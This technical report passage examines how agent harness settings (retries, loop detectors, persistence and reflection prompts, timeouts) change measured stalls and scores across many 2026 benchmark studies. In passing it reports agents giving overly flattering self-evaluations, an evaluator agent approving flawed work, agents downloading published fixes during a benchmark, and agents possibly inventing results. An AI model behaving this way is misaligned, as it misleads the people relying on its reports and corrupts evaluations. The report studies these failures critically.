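Retry policies differ even between harnesses running the same model. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 in several agents and kept each one's own rules for failed requests to the model:

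| Agent | Retries of a failed model request | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | up to 3 attempts, plus up to 2 retries in the streaming layer | 300 seconds |
| nanobot | 3 retries, after 1, 2 and 4 seconds | 300 seconds |
| ZeroClaw | none added by the benchmark | 300 seconds |
| Agent-Zero | up to 2 retries, after 1.5 seconds | 1,200 seconds |

A run that crashes or times out scores zero, and the benchmark doesn't rerun it. A short outage at the model's provider could therefore end a run in ZeroClaw but not in nanobot. Waiting between retries uses up time, so the same outage could make one agent crash and another time out. The scores alone would not show that either failure came from the provider.

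Loop detectors create a similar problem. *WorldBench* (2026) labels an agent "got stuck" after five identical actions in a row. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also sets its threshold at five identical calls in a row, but its harness then inserts a reminder and lets the agent continue. An agent that repeats itself five times is therefore recorded as stalled in the first harness but may be recorded as recovering in the second. The second study used its detector in every condition, so its results don't show how much the reminder helped.

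Other evaluators count three identical calls in a row as repetitive action. Using that rule, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found it in 12.4% of one model's samples. The rule would flag the three sensible checks on the test job in the invented run from the first part of this report. It would miss all five attempts to edit a line that doesn't exist, because the agent changed the spelling of the path before it had made three identical calls.

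In the same evaluation, one agent repeatedly said it was quitting but failed to end the run, and was still announcing "I am giving up" at turn 71. If a harness accepts only a particular submission command, an agent that tries to quit early without using it can get stuck in a loop. A text search for statements about giving up would find these cases.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that detects repeated failures and warns the model to change its approach. With a small context window, the model solved 72 of 169 repair tasks using this harness, compared with 43 using the control. But the harness also shortened old tool results and guarded against certain bad commands, and the control had to stop when its window filled. Because of these other differences, the warning could account for much of the gain or almost none of it.

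### Loops caused by harness code

A harness can also keep calling a model in a loop that the model cannot end. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without an effective limit. Their program reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68, across 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved agents that could keep talking to each other indefinitely.

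In the LiteRAG project, the program asks a model for a plan until it receives one it can parse. It ignores parsing errors, asks again if it rejects a plan, and has no limit on the number of requests. A model that can't produce the required format would therefore keep the program running, even if the model gave the same reasonable answer every time.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop for empty replies. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and asks again, so the history grows with every failure. Someone reading the log of a long run would see a model that kept ignoring a request, but not that the program had no other way to handle an empty reply.

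A limit prevents endless retries only if it covers the whole loop. Suppose an agent may take ten turns, after which a separate checker reviews its work and sends it back if it is wrong. Each run stays within ten turns, but the checker can restart the agent any number of times.

Hou and colleagues read the code without running the agents, so their study shows that these loops are possible but not how often they occur. The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but that share is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because their program can miss loops and doesn't look for agents that fail to make progress without looping. An evaluator can test a harness directly by replacing the model with a script that always returns an empty reply, then one that always returns a malformed call, then one that always requests the same failing tool. If any of these runs continues past the intended limit,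 the fault is in the harness, since no model took part.

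## Prompting for persistence and reflection

The engineer who writes a harness can also try to prevent stalls by asking the model to behave differently. Three instructions are common in agent prompts, and each is meant to change a different kind of stall:

| Instruction | Stall it should reduce | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going until the task is done | premature quits, including stopping to ask a question nobody will answer | loops and cut-off runs, especially on tasks that can't be solved |
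| Review what went wrong before trying again | loops and repeated failures | tokens spent on explanations that don't change the next action |
| Check the work before submitting | submitting work that the agent wrongly believes is finished | repeated testing of work that was already correct |

Many prompts contain all three, so a change in the score rarely shows which of them mattered.

### Reminders to keep going

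The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 three reminders: keep going until the request is completely resolved, look things up with tools instead of guessing, and plan before each tool call and reflect on its result. Together, the reminders raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%".

OpenAI doesn't say whether the roughly 20% gain from the three reminders means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the tasks in OpenAI's harness. If that score included the reminders, the score without them would have been about 35% on the first reading and 46% on the second. Asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the reminder to keep going. Subtracting the planning gain from the total wouldn't isolate that reminder's effect,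 because the reminder about tools may have contributed too, and the three may affect one another.

The reminder to keep going could plausibly help because a model accustomed to chat may announce its next step instead of taking it, which ends the run if the harness treats any message without a tool call as final. OpenAI's sample prompt addresses this by instructing the model to actually make a tool call whenever it says it will.

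Early stopping didn't end with GPT-4.1. OpenAI describes forms of it in *Using GPT-5.1*, *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, and Anthropic does so in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*:

| Model | What the developer observed | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | may end long tasks without a complete solution | tell it to persist and to favor action |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | can stop abruptly when the prompt asks for plans or status updates | remove those requests, and in evaluations ask for a "non-interactive" mode |
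| GPT-6 Astra | asks questions where users may expect it to make an assumption | treat a request for action as permission to act |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | may propose a next step and wait | take authorized steps, and check every part of the request before ending |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | sometimes announces its next step, or asks permission for work the user already requested | say that no user is watching, and do any work promised in the last paragraph |

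OpenAI calls GPT-5.1's behavior "promptable", but neither company says how much these newer prompts reduce early stopping. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 sometimes ended runs prematurely in its minimal reasoning mode, and for GPT-6.2 it suggests higher reasoning effort to help the model persist through final checks. An evaluator who changes the prompt and the reasoning effort together won't know which change reduced quitting.

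The entry for GPT-5.3-Codex contrasts with the result for GPT-4.1, whose score rose when it was asked for a plan. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI advises against such requests only for earlier Codex models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex still has the problem. Either way, a prompt that helped one model can cause another to quit.

Instructions can also reach the model from outside the prompt. OpenAI's Codex harness automatically adds a project's `AGENTS.md` files, which contain instructions for agents, to the conversation. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in these files may make GPT-6 Astra pause early. If a task's repository contains a line such as "ask before changing the database", an evaluator could mistake an agent that stops to ask for one that has given up.

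### The user who isn't there

Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 opens by telling the model that it is working autonomously and that the user can't answer questions during the task. Anthropic says this opening "carries much of the effect". That suggests more of these stops come from a wrong assumption about the situation, which a plain statement of fact can correct, than from an unwillingness to continue. Anthropic also warns that the prompt can make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous.

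METR saw the same assumption in GPT-5 when it compared harnesses in February 2026. At the end of many runs in Codex, the model wrote a short report and offered further help, such as committing its changes to git, although no user was present. METR thought the model might be poorly aware of its situation, and that the lack of dialogue might be unfamiliar to it. Such an offer is harmless once the work is finished, but it ends the run early if the agent makes it with half the task left.

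METR's author expected that small changes to Codex and Claude Code, such as prompts against giving up early, could make agents perform "moderately better". METR didn't test this, but the estimate is still useful because the author had read the transcripts. It is much more modest than OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning.

Newer models may need fewer instructions overall. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of the company's internal coding evaluations. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

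Neither result isolates the effect of reminders to persist, and Anthropic still recommends one for Fable 5.1. "No measurable loss" also depends on which evaluations a company runs, as the word limit in Claude Code showed. Only testing can therefore show whether an old reminder helps, harms or has no effect on a new model.

### Asking the agent to review its failures

Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) made reflection a separate step in the harness. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the harness treated an agent as stuck if it repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote down what had gone wrong, and the harness reset the environment and started a new attempt with that note in the prompt. Shinn and colleagues also restarted the comparison agents at the same points, but without a note.

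Later comparisons have often been less careful to separate the effect of reflection from the effect of extra attempts. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested eight models on nine kinds of task, once with ReAct and once with Reflexion. Scores mostly rose with Reflexion, and GPT-4o went from 81.8% to 98.2% on 55 online shopping tasks. But Reflexion also gave the agents repeated cycles. GPT-4o would have reached about 97% without reflection if it had made a second, independent attempt at every task it failed, with a reliable signal that it had failed. Real attempts are less independent, so reflection may have helped, but we can't tell from these scores how much.

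In Zhou and colleagues' tables, the five reasoning models gained about 15 points from Reflexion, averaged over the nine kinds of task, and the three ordinary models gained about 13. This doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning models gained less. Reflexion may also have hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one kind of task, since its accuracy at selecting tools fell from 61.8% to 18.2%.

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) provides a much better controlled test of a prompt, using agents for computer-aided engineering. One group of runs used a basic prompt, and the other added an instruction to reflect on the case files and the solver script before running the solver. The harness, the number of repairs allowed and the scoring stayed the same. Each group solved 106 of 110 tasks.

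The paper's explanation is that modern coding models already reread and revise their work without being told to. That is plausible, but with only four failures left, the instruction could have raised the score by at most 3.6 points. The test therefore shows that the instruction to reflect was unnecessary on tasks the agent had nearly mastered, but it provides little evidence about harder tasks, on which agents stall more often.

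*ReflCtrl* (2025) offers some support for that explanation from outside agent research. On mathematics and general reasoning questions, its method suppressed much of the models' reflection and cut reasoning tokens by up to 43.2% while preserving accuracy. Redundant reflection was particularly common in stronger models. If a model already reflects more than it needs to, prompting it to reflect more is more likely to add tokens than correct answers.

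In *ReGRPO* (2026), allowing free-form reflection during reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.8 points on one set of tool-using tasks and 2.5 on another, compared with the same kind of training without reflection. A fixed format that tied each reflection to a correction added about 2 more points on both. These gains are modest even with training, and they don't show how much a prompt alone would help. They do suggest that reflection helps more when it has to lead to a specific correction. A prompt can include a similar requirement, like the one in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) that makes the model write a diagnosis and then a corrected tool call.

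All of these comparisons measure success, which is different from repetition. Gumaan's experiments with blocked calls showed that an agent can stop repeating itself and remain just as stuck.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that a model may repeat its mistake when it reviews its work. When they asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without outside information, accuracy often fell. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, and an agent wouldn't normally have those answers.

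The usual reply is that agents do get outside information. A coding agent can run its program and see the error, whereas a model reviewing an essay answer gets no such feedback. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes CRITIC, a method that requires the model to check its work with a tool, such as a code interpreter or a search, before accepting a revision. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that Codex produces better work when it can verify that work, and suggests including steps to reproduce the problem.

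An agent's reflection is only as reliable as the feedback it receives. In the harness OpenAI describes for GPT-4.1, the file-editing tool always prints "Done!", whether or not the edit worked, and any sign of failure appears in the lines above. An agent that reads only the last line will mistake a failed edit for a successful one. Passing tests can also mislead, since they may not cover what the task requires, and OpenAI's sample prompt reminds GPT-4.1 that hidden tests exist.

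Both sides can be right about different stalls. If a command fails with an informative error, the agent has evidence to review. If an agent has spent twenty steps on an approach that produces plausible but wrong output, and no tool reveals the mistake, asking it to reflect may lead it to confidently defend the approach.

### Self-evaluation and separate evaluators

While building a harness for long coding and design projects, Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test gives a yes or no answer, but poor judgment also hindered agents on tasks with checkable results.

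Anthropic addressed this by having a second agent judge the work. This evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems but then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, found judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt. After several rounds, its grading became reasonable. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator skeptical is far easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

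Several features of the harness gave the evaluator more to go on than a second opinion:

- It clicked through the running application as a user would, and tested the interface and the database.
- Before each stage of the work, the two agents agreed on what would count as done. One stage had 27 criteria.
- If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the first agent received detailed feedback.

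Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare this harness with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced a game that Anthropic could play. But the harness cost over 20 times as much, and it also included a planning agent and a much longer specification. The comparison covers one request and doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, and no one tried giving a single agent 20 times the budget.

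The evaluator's benefit also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the build and found it unnecessary for work the model could already do reliably. On a harder task, building a music production program, the evaluator still caught an audio recording button that did not record. The agent had quit prematurely, which was easy to miss because the feature looked complete.

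An agent may recognize a problem and still not act on it. In one run that METR describes, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and realized only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR's write-up suggests that the model might have a strong drive to check off list items and an aversion to unchecking them. That is a guess from a single run, and the harness may have contributed, since Claude Code's prompt encourages to-do lists.

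The agent would have needed an instruction about what to do next, such as "if the result is poor and budget remains, start a new plan". An instruction to check its work would not have been enough, because it had already judged its result correctly. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex tells the model to mark every item on its plan as done, blocked or canceled before finishing. That guards against leaving items open, but an agent can still follow it and stop after completing every step of a bad plan.

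### Too much persistence

Telling an agent to keep going assumes the task can be done. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-4.1 tells the model not to end its turn until it has solved the problem, and adds that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. The prompt suits a benchmark of repairs with known solutions. If a task depends on a server that refuses access, the same prompt gives the agent false information and no acceptable way to stop.

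Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that agents have trouble stopping even without a reminder to persist, and so did Woo and colleagues. Neither study tested such a reminder, so its effect on impossible tasks remains uncertain, but a prompt that forbids stopping could plausibly make agents exhaust their budgets and invent results more often.

Extra work can be wasteful on solvable tasks too. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra may test small changes more broadly than they require. In Anthropic's design experiments, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so an agent that kept revising sometimes made its work worse. Some tasks also limit resources other than tokens, and telling an agent to be more persistent doesn't restore what it has used. METR gave Opus 4.5 a task with a fixed number of queries to a function, and in several runs in Claude Code the agent used up most of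 them with a script that didn't print the results.

Recent prompts therefore tend to combine instructions to persist with conditions for stopping. The GPT-5.3-Codex prompt tells the model to finish the task, but also to stop and summarize if it keeps rereading or editing the same files without clear progress. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 lets the model end its turn when only the user can supply what it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against words like "always" and "never" for judgment calls such as whether to keep trying, and recommends stating stopping conditions instead. However, the experiments on budgets showed that models may not follow such conditions.

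### Adding one instruction at a time

An evaluator can measure these effects with a fairly small experiment. It starts from a short prompt that describes the task and the tools, and tells the agent to finish by either submitting a solution or explaining why the task is blocked. Every version of the prompt needs the second option because without it an agent can't respond correctly to an impossible task.

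The evaluator then makes four more versions of the short prompt, each with one added instruction. The first tells the agent that no user is available, the second to keep going until the task is done, the third to review each failure before the next attempt, and the fourth to check its work before submitting. The model, harness version, reasoning effort and budget stay fixed. The budget should be generous, and the prompt should not mention it, because a stated limit can change when an agent stops.

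About a third of the tasks should be unsolvable. The easiest way to make them is to copy a solvable task and remove something essential, such as a data file or access to a server, while leaving enough evidence for the agent to discover the problem. A person should confirm that no workaround exists. The following results are invented, for 40 solvable and 20 unsolvable tasks:

| Prompt | Solvable: solved | Solvable: quit early | Solvable: cut off | Unsolvable: reported as blocked | Unsolvable: cut off | Unsolvable: false solution |
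|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 22 | 12 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| No user available | 27 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep going | 28 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Review failures | 23 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Check before submitting | 25 | 9 | 6 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Across solvable and blocked tasks combined, telling the agent that no user is available gives the most correct outcomes, 44 out of 60, compared with 39 for the short prompt and 37 for "keep going". With "keep going", the agent solves the most tasks, but only one more than with "no user available", and it correctly reports eight fewer blocked tasks. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may still choose "keep going" and accept the wasted runs. It is a poor choice for studying how the model responds to hopeless tasks, because the prompt would cause much of the behavior under study.

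One run per task is too few to tell whether a difference of this size is real. If the six extra solutions from "keep going" came from eight tasks that improved and two that got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time even if the instruction had no effect. Several runs per task would help, as would more tasks on which the short prompt leads to quitting, since a persistence reminder can't do much for the others.

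The evaluator can also start from a full prompt and remove one group of instructions at a time, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.6. This shows whether each group still makes a difference in the full prompt, which may not match its effect when added alone to a short one. For example, if "no user available" and "keep going" prevent the same quits, adding either to the short prompt will appear to help, but removing only one from the full prompt will appear to make no difference.

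## Comparing harnesses with the model held fixed

Most evaluators choose a whole harness, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, and accept its prompts, tools, timeouts and history rules as a package. To see how much that choice matters, researchers run one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the settings, so it can't show which setting caused a difference.

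*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies of agent behavior often gave each agent a different model, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness. It also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from run length. If agents with shorter runs solve more tasks, their harnesses may search more efficiently, end runs early or have low step limits.

### Rerunning the same setup

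A model's output varies from run to run, so two equally good harnesses will usually get different scores. Researchers at Shandong University measured this chance variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running the same model in the same harness on the same tasks again. If $b$ of the $n$ tasks are solved only in the first run and $c$ only in the second, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{score difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

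Suppose two runs each solve 20 of 45 tasks, including three that the other run fails. The flip rate is 6 in 45, or 13%, although the scores are identical.

On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching between Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode also flipped 13%, and switching the model flipped 26%. To check whether a harness reliably does better on particular tasks, the researchers looked at two Qwen models they had run twice in every harness. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved the task in each run. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of those cases, and a different one succeeded each time in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

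These flip rates determine how many tasks a comparison needs. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a 5-point difference would reach it four times in five. A single run can still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and by 3.4 in the second. The 3.4-point lead was statistically significant on its own, but the average lead of 1.8 points over both runs was not.

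The harnesses also need to run under comparable conditions. The Shandong researchers cite one study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The researchers' own early runs had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. The researchers discarded those results and blocked the network. Otherwise, a harness with better web tools could have scored higher by making the fix easier to find.

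### Success rates on coding tasks

The Shandong study covers seven models, four of which also ran on the larger task set. The table gives the percentage of those tasks solved, averaged over both runs where there was a rerun:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
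| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Averaged over the four models, scores with the two harnesses differed by 0.2 points, and for each model the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. An evaluator running a similar test of coding ability would probably get much the same score with either harness.

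OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. It limits each reply to 32,000 tokens and doesn't prompt the model to continue if the model reaches that limit while reasoning. This ended 34 of the 447 runs, and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent hadn't changed any files, and these runs lasted a median of 11 steps. They would look like premature quits to anyone who counted only steps and edits. Claude Code also cut off replies in 52 of its runs, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one run this way.

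Adding Claude Code's "continue" message to OpenCode made little difference. The researchers reran 41 of the affected tasks twice with the original harness and twice with the message added. The success rates were 58.5% without the message and 63.4% with it, a gap well within chance. Most of the recovery came from trying again, since the model didn't always write such a long reply on the reruns. Raising the reply limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

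With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, so OpenCode wasn't a worse harness in general. Its average lead of 14 percentage points is the largest of 21 differences measured on a small set of tasks, so part of it may be luck. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

Two other comparisons of coding harnesses gave similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 repair tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6–96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0–97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Each setup had only one counted attempt per task, so the remaining 65%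 can't be divided between chance and any tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks.

The choice of harness can matter even when it explains little of the variance. If half of all runs used a harness that solved 92.5% of tasks and half used one that solved 97.5%, the harness would explain only 1.3% of the variance, though most readers would care about the 5-point gap.

METR compared two companies' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, with its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. At each step, Triframe prompts the model for advice and several possible actions, has the model rate the actions, and carries out the best one. METR measured each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and then recalculated it many times from random redraws of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, which favors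 neither harness. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not significantly. For each model, METR used whichever of its own harnesses seemed better in preliminary measurements, so this was a demanding test for Claude Code and Codex.

Updating a harness can change it as much as replacing it. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 repair tasks. The success rate didn't improve significantly, while token use and tool calls nearly doubled. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small change between two releases, but a large, steady improvement across all 35 should have been visible. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks. Changes to the code that manages context or communicates with the model were most often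 followed by worse results. Some of these correlations may be coincidences, because the study covered only 35 releases and examined many features of each.

### Different failures at similar success rates

Harnesses with similar scores can differ greatly in how their runs fail. Vats and Golev (2026, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each run had a 15-minute limit. With Qwen, the harnesses solved 48–50% of the tasks. With MiniMax, OpenCode and OpenHands solved 46% and Goose solved 38%, but even that gap could be due to chance.

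They then sorted the runs by how they ended. A run that raised an error counts under the error even if it passed the tests, so the solved column is slightly lower than the success rates imply:

| Harness and model | Solved | Stopped without declaring completion | Declared completion but failed | Turn limit | Time limit | Crash or setup fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 23 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
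| Goose, MiniMax | 17 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 25 | 15 | 0 | no limit | 5 | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 22 | 16 | 0 | no limit | 10 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 25 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 21 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Vats and Golev conclude that each harness has its own failure pattern regardless of the model. In their reading, Goose stops honestly when stuck, OpenHands continues until it gives a wrong answer or reaches its turn limit, and OpenCode runs out of time.

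The labels don't fully support this. A run counts as a false declaration only if the agent sent a specific finish signal. Goose and OpenCode had no such failures in 200 runs, which suggests that they may not send the signal in a form the analysis could detect. If so, an agent that confidently submitted a wrong answer would appear to have stopped honestly. OpenCode also had no turn limit to reach, whereas the other two had a limit of 40. Goose reached its limit once with Qwen but eight times with MiniMax, so that part of its pattern depended on the model.

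The harnesses still differ when the two kinds of voluntary stop are combined. With Qwen, agents chose to end 20 unsolved runs in Goose, 15 in OpenCode and 9 in OpenHands. Qwen's rate of premature quitting could therefore be reported as 40% or 18%, depending on the harness, although the success rates differed by only 2 points.

OpenCode also had about two idle turns per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose. A turn is idle if the agent neither changes a file nor issues a new shell command. A turn spent only reading a file with a dedicated tool would probably count as idle, so these counts may partly reflect which tools each harness offers.

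The study's best-known result, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is doubtful. With Qwen, Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task, which works out to about 750 per turn over all its runs, while OpenCode's figure comes to about 26,000 per turn. Harnesses normally resend the instructions and the whole history at every turn, which should take far more than 750 tokens. Goose supplied only a single total, which probably leaves out most of this repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. They computed the totals for OpenCode and OpenHands in the same way, and the ratio between those two was 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

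Other studies found less extreme differences in token use and cost. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. In the Shandong study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3 to 4 times as much per run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

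A stall lowers the score only if the agent would otherwise have solved the task. If $q$ is the share of runs that stall and $r$ is the share of those runs that would have succeeded without the stall, then

$$\text{score lost to stalls} = q \times r$$

mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, so a long run eventually overflows the model's context window and ends. In the Shandong data, this ended 11 of its 45 hard runs with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with one for Claude Code and none for OpenCode. But Claude Code and OpenCode both failed on 8 of those 11 tasks too. If their results show what the model could have done, then $q$ is 24%, $r$ is 27%, and the overflows lowered mini-SWE-agent's score by at most 6.7 points. On the larger task set, overflows ended 18 runs and lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. Hard tasks lead to long runs, so the overflows happened mostly on tasks the model would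 have failed anyway.

Giving up early doesn't seem to be the typical failure in these tests. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the median solved run. In the Shandong study, most failed runs ended with the model stopping on its own. These findings would be consistent if agents work for a long time and then submit something they wrongly believe is finished. Such a run counts as a premature quit if usable budget remains, but it is weak evidence about the agent's willingness to continue.

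### Comparisons with large gaps

Other experiments found that the harness matters a great deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. He published his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data, and planned three attempts at each question in each of three harnesses:

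- The basic ReAct loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model writes a plan, carries it out, and then judges whether the answer is good enough or needs more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan without using tools and then follows it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the 86 harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault had ended:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
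|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The 28-point gap for Opus is the headline result, but it is hard to interpret because the fault, which affected only Claude models, ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater and none in ReAct. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may overstate the gap, because the fault tended to occur after the harness had shortened the history, which happens in longer and probably harder runs.

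ReAct also had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The gap between ReAct and the others therefore combines the effects of planning and tools. Starace calls the comparison between the two planning harnesses the clean one. The gap between those two is 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Planner-Actor-Rater did better with Haiku, and planner-then-executor did better with Gemini. GAIA therefore provides evidence of large harness effects for Gemini and Haiku, which are not the models the headline suggests.

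ReAct also used the most tool calls on these questions, averaging 22 per run, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning harnesses. In runs with at least one tool error, agents still reached a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. This recovery rate, as Starace calls it, partly reflects overall success, because a harness that solves more questions will also solve more of those with errors.

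Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared newer models on three sets of computer tasks. The gaps were largest on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The figures are tasks solved out of 63:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code (Claude) or Codex (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
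| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | not tested |

Claude beat GPT-6 Astra by five tasks in OpenHands and lost to it by 19 in Pi. Each task had only one counted run, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but the 24-task change in the gap between the models is far too large to be chance. An evaluator using only Pi would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was much stronger, while one using only OpenHands would have seen little difference.

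Li and colleagues also traced several kinds of stall to harness defaults. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, and this rule stopped 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending a file edit without the required content. These failures made up about 17% of Kimi's runs in OpenHands. Kimi avoided these errors in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

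Pi has no default timeout for shell commands, and 34 of its runs ended up waiting on a command that never returned. In one matched pair of runs, Kimi started an image editor in a way that left the editor waiting for input indefinitely. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds. Kimi then worked out what had gone wrong, found that the edited image had already been saved, and passed the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own timeouts on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which may help explain why it did well there.

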